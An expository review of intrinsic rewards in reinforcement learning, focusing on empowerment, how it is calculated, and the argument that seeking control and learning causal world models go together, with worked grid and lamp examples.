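# Intrinsic motivation and transferable causal world models in learning agents

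## Background: task rewards, intrinsic rewards and causal world models

In research on learning agents, intrinsic motivation means rewarding an agent for something in its own experience, such as surprise or control over its surroundings, regardless of the task it may later have to do. The term comes from psychology, where it covers the things people do for their own sake. Yiu, Allen, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that one such reward, empowerment (roughly, how wide a range of outcomes an agent can reliably bring about), leads learners to build models of cause and effect that they can reuse in new situations. The claim joins two bodies of theory that developed separately: reinforcement learning, which deals with acting for reward, and causal inference, which deals with working out what would follow from a change.

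### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the results of its own actions. At each step it is in some state, which describes its situation, and it chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A Markov decision process formalises this with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a rule for rewards, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the discounted sum of rewards.

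The reward usually comes from outside the agent and is specific to one task, such as points in a game or a signal when a robot reaches its target. Designing such a reward is hard when success is rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest room. Agents trained on that task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also earned an intrinsic reward for surprising outcomes typically learned to reach it every time.

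There are two broad ways to learn a policy. Model-free methods directly adjust a mapping from states to actions, strengthening actions that led to reward. Model-based methods first learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given state, and then use it to choose actions. The usual construction, described in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), has an encoder that compresses the agent's observations into an internal state and a predictor that computes the next state from the current one and an action. To plan, the agent runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor, scores the predicted outcomes against its goal, carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, and then plans again.

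Long before learning agents used world models, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it before acting. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) notes that model-free methods are nevertheless far more popular in practice because they are simple and scale well. Their disadvantages become apparent when the environment changes.

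### An example: the door moves

Suppose, for example, that an agent is in a room of five by five cells. It starts in the south-west corner, a key is in the north-west corner, and a locked door is in the east wall beside the north-east corner. The agent can step in four directions, pick up the key or try the lock, and it earns a reward of 1 when the door opens. The shortest solution takes ten actions: four steps north, pick up the key, four steps east, try the lock. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether it holds the key, so there are 50 states.

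A model-free learner learns a table of 50 entries, one action for each state. The entries for states without the key lead to the north-west corner, where the key is. For states with the key, suppose the entries are "east" as far as the wall, then "north", then "try the lock" in the corner. Now someone moves the door to the south-east corner. Forty-five entries are still correct, because the agent should still fetch the key and then head east. The other five, for states along the east wall with the key, are now wrong, so the agent carries the key to the north-east corner and keeps trying a lock that is no longer there. The table doesn't represent the door's location, so seeing the door in its new place doesn't change what the agent does.

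The simplest predictive model stores what follows each of the six actions in each of the 50 states. After the door moves, 298 of its 300 predictions still hold. The two wrong predictions are for trying the lock with the key in hand, one in the old corner and one in the new. A planner that uses this model makes the same mistake as the table, but only once, because the failed attempt corrects the prediction. The model then predicts no way to open the door, so the agent has to search for the place where the lock works, but it doesn't have to relearn how to walk. The model does even better if the door stays put and the task changes. If the agent is now rewarded for standing in the middle of the room, the planner can find the route without further practice.

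A causal model treats the door's position as a variable. In the model, the door opens when the agent stands beside it, holds the key and tries the lock, so the agent's cell matters only relative to the door. Given the door's new position, a planner finds the new 14-action solution on its first attempt.

However, this comparison favours the causal model partly because of how the example is set up. In the original room, the agent was in the north-east corner always and only when it was beside the door, so no amount of experience there could show which of the two mattered. To find out, the agent would have to move the door or start with a built-in assumption that objects matter rather than coordinates.

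That assumption can make a large difference even to an ordinary predictive model. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room grid and measured their prediction errors in the other rooms without further training. The rules of movement were the same everywhere. Errors grew in the unseen rooms when the models received the agent's global coordinates, most of all far outside the range of the training data, but stayed much steadier when the models received distances to nearby obstacles. Mesbah and Wu treat the distance-based result as an optimistic reference because they chose an input that hardly changes when a room shifts, while real observations mix stable and unstable information.

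### Small changes and trained agents

An early case of the same failure comes from Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a leading model-free algorithm at the time, on the standard game and tested it without further training on a version with the paddle raised a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.60 points an episode on the test when it received only images, and 11.10 when it also received the positions of objects. Their system, which learned local rules of cause and effect between objects and used them to plan, averaged 41.42 with the raised paddle and 36.33 on the standard game.

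The result is old, and it is weaker evidence than it appears. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so we don't know how far its score fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, while later studies use 200 million. Another of their tests bears more directly on causes. During training, a brick's colour determined whether hitting it gained or lost a point, and the bricks of each colour were in random positions. In the test, all the bricks that gained a point were on one side. The system with explicit causal rules averaged 5.77 points, compared with 1.55 for A3C with object positions and −3.80 for A3C without them, so only the causal system clearly favoured that side.

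Longer training has not removed the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for instance by stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes scored higher on 13 of the 15 altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard model-free agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Its average across a wider set of altered games still stayed above the level of expert human players, because it started from a very high level.

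Learned world models are brittle too. Maes and colleagues tested several on pushing a block into place. One model succeeded in 50.8% of attempts under normal conditions, 12% with a different pusher colour, and 6% with a different background colour.

Later work has reduced this brittleness. *VIGOR* (2026) reports a training method that raised the average score of DreamerV3, a widely used model-based agent, from 635.3 to 767.8 under visual distractions it had not seen in training. In robotics, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a system built on video prediction that made some progress on ten tasks absent from its training, where robot models that map observations directly to actions struggled. A better way of learning from existing data can therefore make agents less brittle. Intrinsic rewards, by contrast, affect which data the agent collects.

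### Observing and intervening

One failure that Blüml and colleagues discuss occurs in Pong, a tennis-like game in which the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. Agents trained on the game learn to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to where the ball is, so they play badly when the experimenters hide the opponent or hold it still. The paddle's position had predicted the ball's position very well but had no influence on it.

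Philosophers since Hume have asked how people can learn that one thing causes another when they only observe the two occurring together. Around 2000, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers James Woodward and Clark Glymour worked out a formal answer, now known as the interventionist account. As Gopnik (2024) explains in *Causal Learning*, this account holds that one variable causes another exactly when setting the first from outside would make a difference to the second. In her example, nicotine-stained fingers predict lung cancer, but washing off the stains would not change the risk, whereas giving up smoking would lower it.

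A causal graph makes the difference between observing and intervening exact. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. Smoking has one arrow to stained fingers and another to cancer, but no arrow connects stained fingers and cancer. Observing a variable means learning its value and updating beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which is represented in the graph by deleting every arrow into it, fixing its value, and leaving all the other arrows in place.

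The locked room can supply the numbers. Suppose a lamp above the door lights up whenever the agent holds the key, and the agent tries the lock 100 times at the door, 50 times with the key and 50 without. The door opens on all 50 occasions when the lamp is lit, so the probability of success given a lit lamp is 1. Then an electrician wires the lamp to stay on permanently. Over another 100 attempts with the same mixture, the door opens 50 times, and the probability of success is 0.5. In Pearl's notation,

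P(open | lamp on) = 1, but P(open | do(lamp on)) = 0.5.

A world model fitted to the first hundred attempts could use either the lamp or the key and predict equally well. Only a model with the right arrows correctly predicts the effect of calling an electrician before anyone has called one. A causal world model adds to a predictive one a representation of which variables affect which, so it can predict the results of interventions never tried before. The graph also suggests why such knowledge should transfer, since a change to one mechanism removes or alters a few arrows and leaves the rest of the model usable.

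Reinforcement learning already involves a kind of intervention, since the agent acts and sees what follows. Woodward has described it as a narrow form of causal learning, because it usually covers only the agent's own actions and the rewards that come after them. Not every action is a clean intervention. Yiu and colleagues list the conditions for an ideal one: it must not be caused by the variables under study, it must act directly on its target, and it must not affect later variables by some other route. An agent that tries the lock only when it sees the lamp lit breaks the first condition, and its record of successes will make the lamp look more important than it is. Yiu and colleagues think that deliberate actions often meet the conditions and can then support causal conclusions.

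### Three families of intrinsic reward

If a causal model depends on interventions, what the agent learns depends on which actions it takes. A task reward favours the few actions that lead to the goal, while intrinsic rewards encourage a wider range. Keller and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into three families, much as *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) had done under slightly different names. The boundaries between the families are loose, and some methods combine elements of several.

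Curiosity rewards are given for surprise or information. In the version that Burda and colleagues used, the agent predicts the features of its next observation, and the reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. In the locked room, the agent would get a high reward the first time it tried the lock and the door opened, and less each time after that as its predictions improved.

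Entropy rewards encourage an agent to visit varied states, whether or not those states are predictable. One method, APT, gives more reward the farther the current state is from its nearest neighbours among other states in the agent's experience. An agent that had spent its time by the key would get a larger reward for walking to the south-east corner than for staying there by the key, even if it had a perfect model of how to get to the corner.

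Competence rewards encourage reliable control. DIAYN, for example, gives the agent a set of numbered skills, which are behaviours lasting several steps, and trains a second program to predict from the resulting states which skill is in use. The agent's reward is higher when this program assigns high probability to the correct skill. With four skills, one good solution is for each to take the agent to a different corner of the room. Empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about, is also a competence reward. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, describes competence-seeking in animals as "akin to learning a causal model of the world". The comparison is suggestive, but skills that reach four corners are only policies, and they need not include any representation of why they work.

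### The noisy TV

A well-known weakness of curiosity rewards is that they can draw an agent to random noise. If a television in the environment shows random static, no model can predict the next picture, so the prediction error never falls and an agent rewarded for that error has an incentive to keep watching. Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a TV to their maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

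In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the damage to the world model itself. Their grid has 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern is fixed, and in the other half it changes at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns.

| What the agent earned reward for | Mean error on the fixed patterns |
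|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A model with no knowledge could guess 0.5 for every pixel and be wrong by 0.5 each time, for a total error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error did no better on the learnable half of the grid, because it had spent nearly all its time in the other half. Random movement was a strong baseline because the grid has no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried their remedy in larger environments.

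Subtracting the part of the prediction error that no training can remove refines an old idea. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy TV problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first formulated artificial curiosity in 1991, and the first proposed solution was to reward errors that shrink over time. A later approach computes surprise only from features of the environment that the agent can affect. It ignores an ordinary noisy TV but fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's button presses then produce the noise.

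Yiu and colleagues cite the noisy TV as a reason to prefer empowerment. Pressing the button changes the picture, but the agent cannot choose which picture comes next. A reward for reliable control would give the agent some credit for being able to change the picture or keep it the same, but none for the variety of static. This is a good argument that an agent seeking control would leave the television alone, but what it would learn about the rest of the room is a separate question.

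### Three questions

Gopnik's claim therefore raises three separate questions. The first is whether learners seek control. Answering it requires behavioural experiments that distinguish the desire for control from other motives, since a child who presses a button repeatedly may want control, novelty or just the noise it makes.

The second is whether seeking control produces a causal model. An agent might gain control of its surroundings and store the result as a state-action mapping, like the table in the locked room. An agent can also learn a causal model without seeking control. Kansky and colleagues' system had no intrinsic reward and chose its actions by planning for game points, with an occasional random move. It learned causal rules because its designers had built it to represent objects and look for rules connecting them. If an empowered agent has a good causal model, experiments must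 therefore separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the architecture.

The third is whether the model transfers. A model that is accurate where the agent learned it can fail in the next room if it describes the world in coordinates that do not apply there. Transfer may be zero-shot, with no practice on the new task, or few-shot, with a little, and the new situation may differ in its goal, layout or rules. In the locked room, the agent could use the simple predictive model to reach a new goal without practice, but it needed the causal model to handle a new door position without practice.

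## How empowerment is defined and calculated

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They asked how an organism's sensors and its actuators (the parts it acts with, such as muscles) come to fit each other. Evolution works mainly through deaths, which they thought provide too little feedback to shape each behaviour separately, so they looked for a general measure of how good a situation is. Sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and each lets its owner do more things. As a rule of thumb, players of the board game Othello also prefer positions that leave them more moves. Empowerment extends this idea to any agent, but counts only the differences that the agent can both bring about and perceive.

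Eyes add nothing to the empowerment of an animal that lives in complete darkness, because nothing it does changes what it sees. If the animal could produce flashes of light, its eyes would add to its empowerment even if the flashes had no other use. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre, scoring each design by the agent's empowerment. The best sensors recorded roughly where the agent was relative to the source when it was nearby, but only the direction of the source when it was far away.

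### Control in bits

The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication over noisy channels. Its basic quantity is entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits. The mutual information between an action A and the state S′ that follows is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

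I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is large when outcomes vary. The second is large when the same action has unpredictable results. High mutual information therefore requires outcomes that are both varied and reliable. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over its actions. The environment determines how likely each outcome is after each action, so only p(a) can vary. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any p(a) can achieve. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions through the environment to its sensors.

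Four devices show how the two terms combine:

| Device | H(S′), in bits | H(S′ given A), in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dimmer with eight reliable settings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dial with eight positions that lands at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two-way switch that works 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The dial is a small example of the noisy TV problem. For the unreliable switch, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so a failure rate of one in ten reduces the agent's control by nearly half. A switch that always did the opposite of its label would still give a full bit of control, because the agent could learn to use it backwards.

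The reason for taking the maximum is clearest when many actions have the same effect. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose each action with equal probability, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose either outcome. The maximum is 1 bit, reached when the agent chooses the last action with probability one half.

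Taking the maximum also makes empowerment independent of the agent's habits. Someone who never touches a light switch has the same 1 bit of control over it as someone who uses it every day.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish causing an outcome from predicting it. If an agent presses a dead button whenever it notices that a lamp is about to light, the presses and the lamp have high mutual information, although the button does nothing. Empowerment scores the dead button zero because its definition sets the action independently of everything else, which makes each action an intervention in Pearl's sense. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) states this explicitly, using the probability of each outcome given an intervention on the action. However, empowerment is a single number for each state, so it does not show which variables carry the agent's influence from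 its action to the outcome.

### Floors, corners and boxes

When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. On open floor it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it in place, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

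Empowerment depends on objects as well as space. In the locked room, an agent in an ordinary corner can reach three outcomes. In the corner with the key it can reach a fourth, because picking up the key changes the state, so empowerment there is 2 bits until the agent takes the key.

Empowerment depends just as much on what the agent perceives. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an open grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. Without the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box lowered it slightly in nearby cells, to as little as 5.86, because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79, but only if the agent's sensors registered where the box was. If they didn't, empowerment stayed at 5.93 everywhere, even though the agent could still move the box.

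*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 review, notes that an agent must also distinguish between states of its environment to use empowerment to guide its actions. Suppose two rooms have identical levers, but pushing the lever up turns the light on in one room and off in the other. Each room gives 1 bit of control, but an agent that cannot tell which room it is in has none.

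A richer sensor does not always make empowerment more useful. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions would then produce a different outcome, so all states would have the same maximal empowerment and the agent could not use it to choose between them.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

If outcomes are uncertain, counting states is not enough, and one has to search for the best p(a). The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which according to *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds* (2023), a paper on communication channels, Blahut and Arimoto introduced independently in 1972. It works as follows:

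1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, given those probabilities.
3. Score each action by how much its own outcomes differ from the overall pattern. The score is d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)], summed over the outcomes s′.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
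5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, which equals the mutual information, has almost stopped changing.

In the corner of the grid, three of the agent's five actions leave it in place. If it chooses all five with equal probability, it stays 60% of the time and reaches each neighbouring cell 20% of the time, which gives a mutual information of 1.37 bits. Each redundant action scores 0.74 and each real move scores 2.32. After step 4, each redundant action has a probability of 1/9 and each real move has a probability of 1/3. This makes all three outcomes equally likely, so the algorithm reaches the correct answer of 1.58 bits in one round.

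Noise makes the search longer. Suppose a lamp is on, and the agent can either leave it alone or press a sticky switch that turns it off half the time. Equal probabilities give 0.311 bits of mutual information. One round lowers the probability of pressing to 0.46 and raises the mutual information to 0.317. Further rounds approach the maximum of 0.322, where the agent presses 40% of the time. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) explains that convergence to the maximum is guaranteed. The maximum always lies between the average score and the highest score, so the gap between them limits how far off the current answer can be. For the sticky switch, the starting scores place the maximum between 0.31 and 0.42.

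### Several steps ahead

One step is often too short to show what a place offers. An agent in the middle of a tiny cell has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, provided no wall is directly beside it. Researchers therefore let A stand for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the state after the last of them. On an unbounded grid, Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells within reach as 2n² + 2n + 1. The number of action sequences is 5ⁿ, which grows much faster:

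| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 841 | 9.72 |

On a grid without noise, one can count the cells the agent can reach instead of going through every action sequence. With noise, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to treat every sequence as a separate action. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) estimate in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the computation this takes grows as Nᴷ × S² for N actions, K steps and S states. If the agent's state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, S is 2⁴⁰⁰.

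Looking further ahead can also erase the differences in empowerment between good and bad positions. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough steps can reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands.

### Where the transition probabilities come from

All of these calculations use p(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The experimenter supplies these probabilities in the grid examples, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn them.

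The simplest way to estimate the transition probabilities needed to calculate empowerment is to count how often each action in each state leads to each next state. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each person and artificial agent recorded playing Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, and then applies the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to the resulting frequencies. It treats an untried action as equally likely to lead to any state, so that action adds little or no empowerment.

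Jung and colleagues studied simulated physical systems, where states vary continuously and the exact same state rarely recurs. Their agent fitted a statistical model to the transitions it had observed and predicted several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model. It estimated empowerment from these predictions, used the estimates to decide where to go next, and updated the model with what happened there.

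An agent needs a predictive world model before it can calculate its empowerment in either of these ways. The designers, rather than the reward, provide the means of learning that model.

Errors in the model carry over into the empowerment estimate. Suppose an agent tries each of the eight positions of the random dial once. It will see about five different results on average, and in its records each position will appear to reliably produce the one result observed there. Five apparently reliable outcomes give an estimate of 2.32 bits, but the true value is zero. With little data, noise can therefore mislead an agent seeking empowerment in much the same way as it misleads a curious one.

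The way the agent chooses its actions can also mislead it. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) points out that measuring the effect of actions generally requires either a full model of the system or random actions that are independent of everything else. Records of ordinary behaviour are enough under certain conditions, such as when the agent can observe the whole state. If the agent that presses its dead button just before the lamp lights doesn't record the cue it was responding to, it meets none of these conditions.

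### Skills and discriminators

Modern learning agents often receive images and act over hundreds of steps, so they cannot list all states and action sequences. The way around this starts from the symmetry of mutual information, which can also be written

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

In this form, an agent has control to the extent that someone who saw only the outcome could work out what it had done. One can train a neural network, the discriminator, to make that guess. If q(a | s, s′) is the probability that the network assigns to the action actually taken, then

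I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. It equals the mutual information when the discriminator's probabilities are exactly right, and falls below it otherwise. For the switch that works 90% of the time, a discriminator that is 90% confident in the more likely answer gives the correct 0.53 bits. One that is 70% confident gives 0.36 bits, and one that is 99% confident gives 0.32. Training the discriminator therefore improves the estimate, while changing the agent's behaviour can raise the mutual information itself.

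Mohamed and Rezende used this bound to estimate empowerment from images. The bound requires only samples of what followed each action, so their system did not need to calculate transition probabilities. On grids with at most 400 states, which were small enough for exact calculation, the estimates peaked in the same places as the true values.

Their agent still evaluated sequences of actions fixed in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) showed that this can badly underestimate an agent's control. In one grid, only left and right moves were safe on half the squares, and only up and down moves on the rest. A wrong move sent the agent to a trap. Because moves sometimes failed, an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of square it was on. The calculated empowerment was low and fell as the sequences got longer, even though an agent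 that observed its position as it moved could cross the area safely.

They therefore replaced action sequences with skills, each of which is a policy that responds to the current state. The agent picks a skill z, follows it to the end, and receives the reward

r = log₂ q(z | s′) − log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. In another grid, which pushed the agent in a random direction after 20% of its steps, they trained 30 equally likely skills. A confident, correct guess earned close to log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, and the skills learned to end in different parts of the grid.

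*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, which extended the approach to simulated robots. DIAYN gives a reward at every state, whereas the earlier method used only the final state. It also encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which makes the skills differ more from one another. It keeps all skills equally likely, because when Eysenbach and colleagues let the earlier method learn p(z), the probability of choosing each skill, it soon concentrated on a handful and the others were not trained. DIAYN produced running, hopping and flipping without any task reward, but none of the skills it learned for a four-legged robot walked in a straight line.

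*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) defines empowerment as the mutual information between skills and future states, maximised over the distribution of skills, p(z). The paper notes that practical methods instead fix p(z) and train the policies behind the skills. This changes what the method maximises, and the result depends on how many skills the designer chooses to train. For example, an agent with four skills can never score above 2 bits, however many outcomes it can reach.

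It is also less clear that these agents have a world model. A discriminator infers skills from their outcomes, and does not by itself predict what an untried action would do. Bastankhah and colleagues regard the discriminator as an implicit model of the parts of the world that the agent can control. Gregor and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that the aim was control and that agents can often control an environment well without understanding much about it.

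### A property, an estimate and a reward

Researchers use "empowerment" for several different things, but strictly it is a property of a state, given the agent's body and the environment. A working light switch gives 1 bit of empowerment to any agent that can press it and see the lamp, even if the agent has never pressed it.

An agent can only estimate its empowerment from its own experience. Lidayan and colleagues call their version of this estimate "experienced empowerment" and sum it over all states, so a player's total can rise by trying new actions in familiar states as well as by reaching new ones. Under their method, the light switch would add nothing to the total until the player had used it.

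Empowerment can also serve as a reward for moving to states that have more of it. At each step, the agent chooses the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment. In an empty room, the agent moves away from the walls. In a two-room grid with a locked door between the rooms, Mohamed and Rezende found that empowerment was highest near the key at first, and near the door once the agent had the key. The reward in skill learning instead trains the agent to do more distinguishable things from where it starts, which need not lead it to states with more options.

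A reward for reaching empowered states does not necessarily encourage learning. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment was not designed for exploration. An agent in a state with high empowerment has no reason to leave, even if it knows little about the rest of its environment, and an agent that values untried switches at zero has no reason to try them. Gregor and colleagues suggest that agents should seek the states where they expect to have the most control after learning. Gopnik and colleagues likewise emphasise empowerment gain, an increase in empowerment. An agent can increase its empowerment by finding out what an unfamiliar switch does, but it may also do so without learning anything, by walking into a room full of familiar switches.

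## The argument that seeking control and learning causes are one process

Gopnik (2024) argues in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* that learning causes and gaining control each lead to the other. This is a stronger claim than the uncontroversial one that knowing what causes what helps people get things done. She writes that agents that learn an accurate causal model "will necessarily increase their empowerment", and that agents that increase their empowerment will acquire a more accurate causal model, if only an implicit one.

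Gopnik posted the paper in April 2024 and presented it that December at a meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. By then she had added "Gain" to the title, making it *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*. The addition matters because learning is a change. Someone who has always had a well-stocked workshop may have high empowerment without learning anything new, so the thesis can only be about increases in empowerment. Yiu and colleagues restated the thesis in nearly the same words in 2025 and tested parts of it on children and adults.

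### Two gaps in the Bayesian theory

The usual theory of causal learning is Bayesian. The learner gives a probability to each graph in a set of possible causal graphs and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Preschool children often reach the conclusions this method would produce, but it is hard to see how, because the number of possible graphs grows so fast as variables are added. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸.

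Some psychologists propose that children consider a small sample of graphs instead of all of them, but Gopnik still regards the search problem as unsolved. Others propose that innate knowledge rules out most graphs in advance. Yiu and colleagues object that causal learning is valuable because it covers things that innate knowledge could not, such as how a TV remote works.

The Bayesian theory also does not explain why a learner would carry out experiments, as children constantly do. It specifies only what to conclude from an intervention. Reinforcement learning does explain why an agent acts, but the motive is usually an external reward, and the agent learns about its surroundings only as far as that helps it get more reward.

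An empowerment reward would give a learner a reason to experiment whatever the task. Gopnik thinks it could also make the search easier. A child could find single arrows by looking for actions that outcomes reliably follow, and combine the arrows later, without having to compare whole graphs. With ten actions and ten outcomes, there are only 100 pairs to check. An infant might notice that moving a stick moves whatever it touches, and later use a stick to pull in a toy. Gopnik concedes that mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, and suggests that children may begin with simple correlations between actions and outcomes.

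The saving covers only part of the problem. A list of which actions affect which outcomes doesn't show how the outcomes affect one another, and combining the causal links correctly may require a further search.

### The premises

The argument starts from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. An agent's empowerment is high when varying its actions reliably varies the outcome. If those actions count as interventions, any outcome the agent can control is an effect of its actions, so looking for control means looking for causal relations. Conversely, an agent that knows a causal relation knows what to change to get a different outcome, which gives it more control.

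Gopnik supports this with causal pluralism, the view that causal relations have little in common except that changing one thing changes another. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is among those who defend it. One billiard ball moves another, a belief and a desire lead to an action, and relativistic physics has causal relations that look like neither. Psychologists often compare causal learning to vision, in which the brain works back from flat images on the retina to a three-dimensional scene whose shape doesn't depend on what the viewer does. Gopnik doubts that there is a single causal structure that learners could recover in the same way. If supporting interventions is all that causal relations share, a learner that finds every relation it could use for control has found every causal relation.

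But pluralism does not by itself make causal structure depend on agents. Woodward's (2007) *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* defines an intervention without mentioning people. A natural event counts as an intervention on X if it changes X and could affect Y only through X. On this definition, whether one lamp lights another is a fact about the lamps, and an agent might control both lamps without knowing whether one lights the other.

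### Two lamps and a button

Suppose pressing a button lights two lamps, A and B. The wiring may be a chain, in which the button lights A and a light sensor facing A turns on B, or the button may be a common cause that powers each lamp separately. Either way, pressing the button lights both lamps and not pressing it leaves both dark. The agent can produce two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. It can have complete control of the button and still not know the wiring, and more practice with the button will not reveal it.

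Now give the agent another action, pressing the button while holding lamp A off:

| Action | Lamps lit in the chain | Lamps lit with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | None | None |
| Press | A and B | A and B |
| Press while holding A off | None | B only |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits |

In the chain, the new action has the same result as doing nothing. With a common cause, it produces a third outcome, and empowerment rises. Empowerment now depends on the wiring because the agent can act on lamp A separately and can see both lamps. An agent that saw only lamp B could produce only two outcomes under either wiring, so its empowerment would be 1 bit.

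Even then, the empowerment value does not identify the graph. Suppose the chain might also run the other way, from the button to B and then to A. Holding A off would leave B lit, so empowerment would be 1.58 bits, the same as with a common cause. To tell this chain from a common cause, the agent also has to try holding B off. If it can hold either lamp off, a common cause gives four outcomes and 2 bits, while each chain gives three outcomes and 1.58 bits. The two chains still have the same empowerment, even though the arrow between the lamps is reversed, but the agent can tell them apart by which action produced which outcome.

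An agent that tries every action to work out its empowerment therefore collects the evidence it needs to identify the wiring. Whether it turns that evidence into a causal graph depends on how it learns.

The example also separates the desire for control from the desire for information. Suppose the agent thinks the wiring is equally likely to be the chain from A to B or the common cause. Pressing while holding A off will show which it is, so the test provides 1 bit of information. The expected gain in empowerment is only 0.29 bits, because the agent is equally likely to gain 0.58 bits or nothing. If the wiring turns out to be the chain, the agent still gains 1 bit of information but no additional control.

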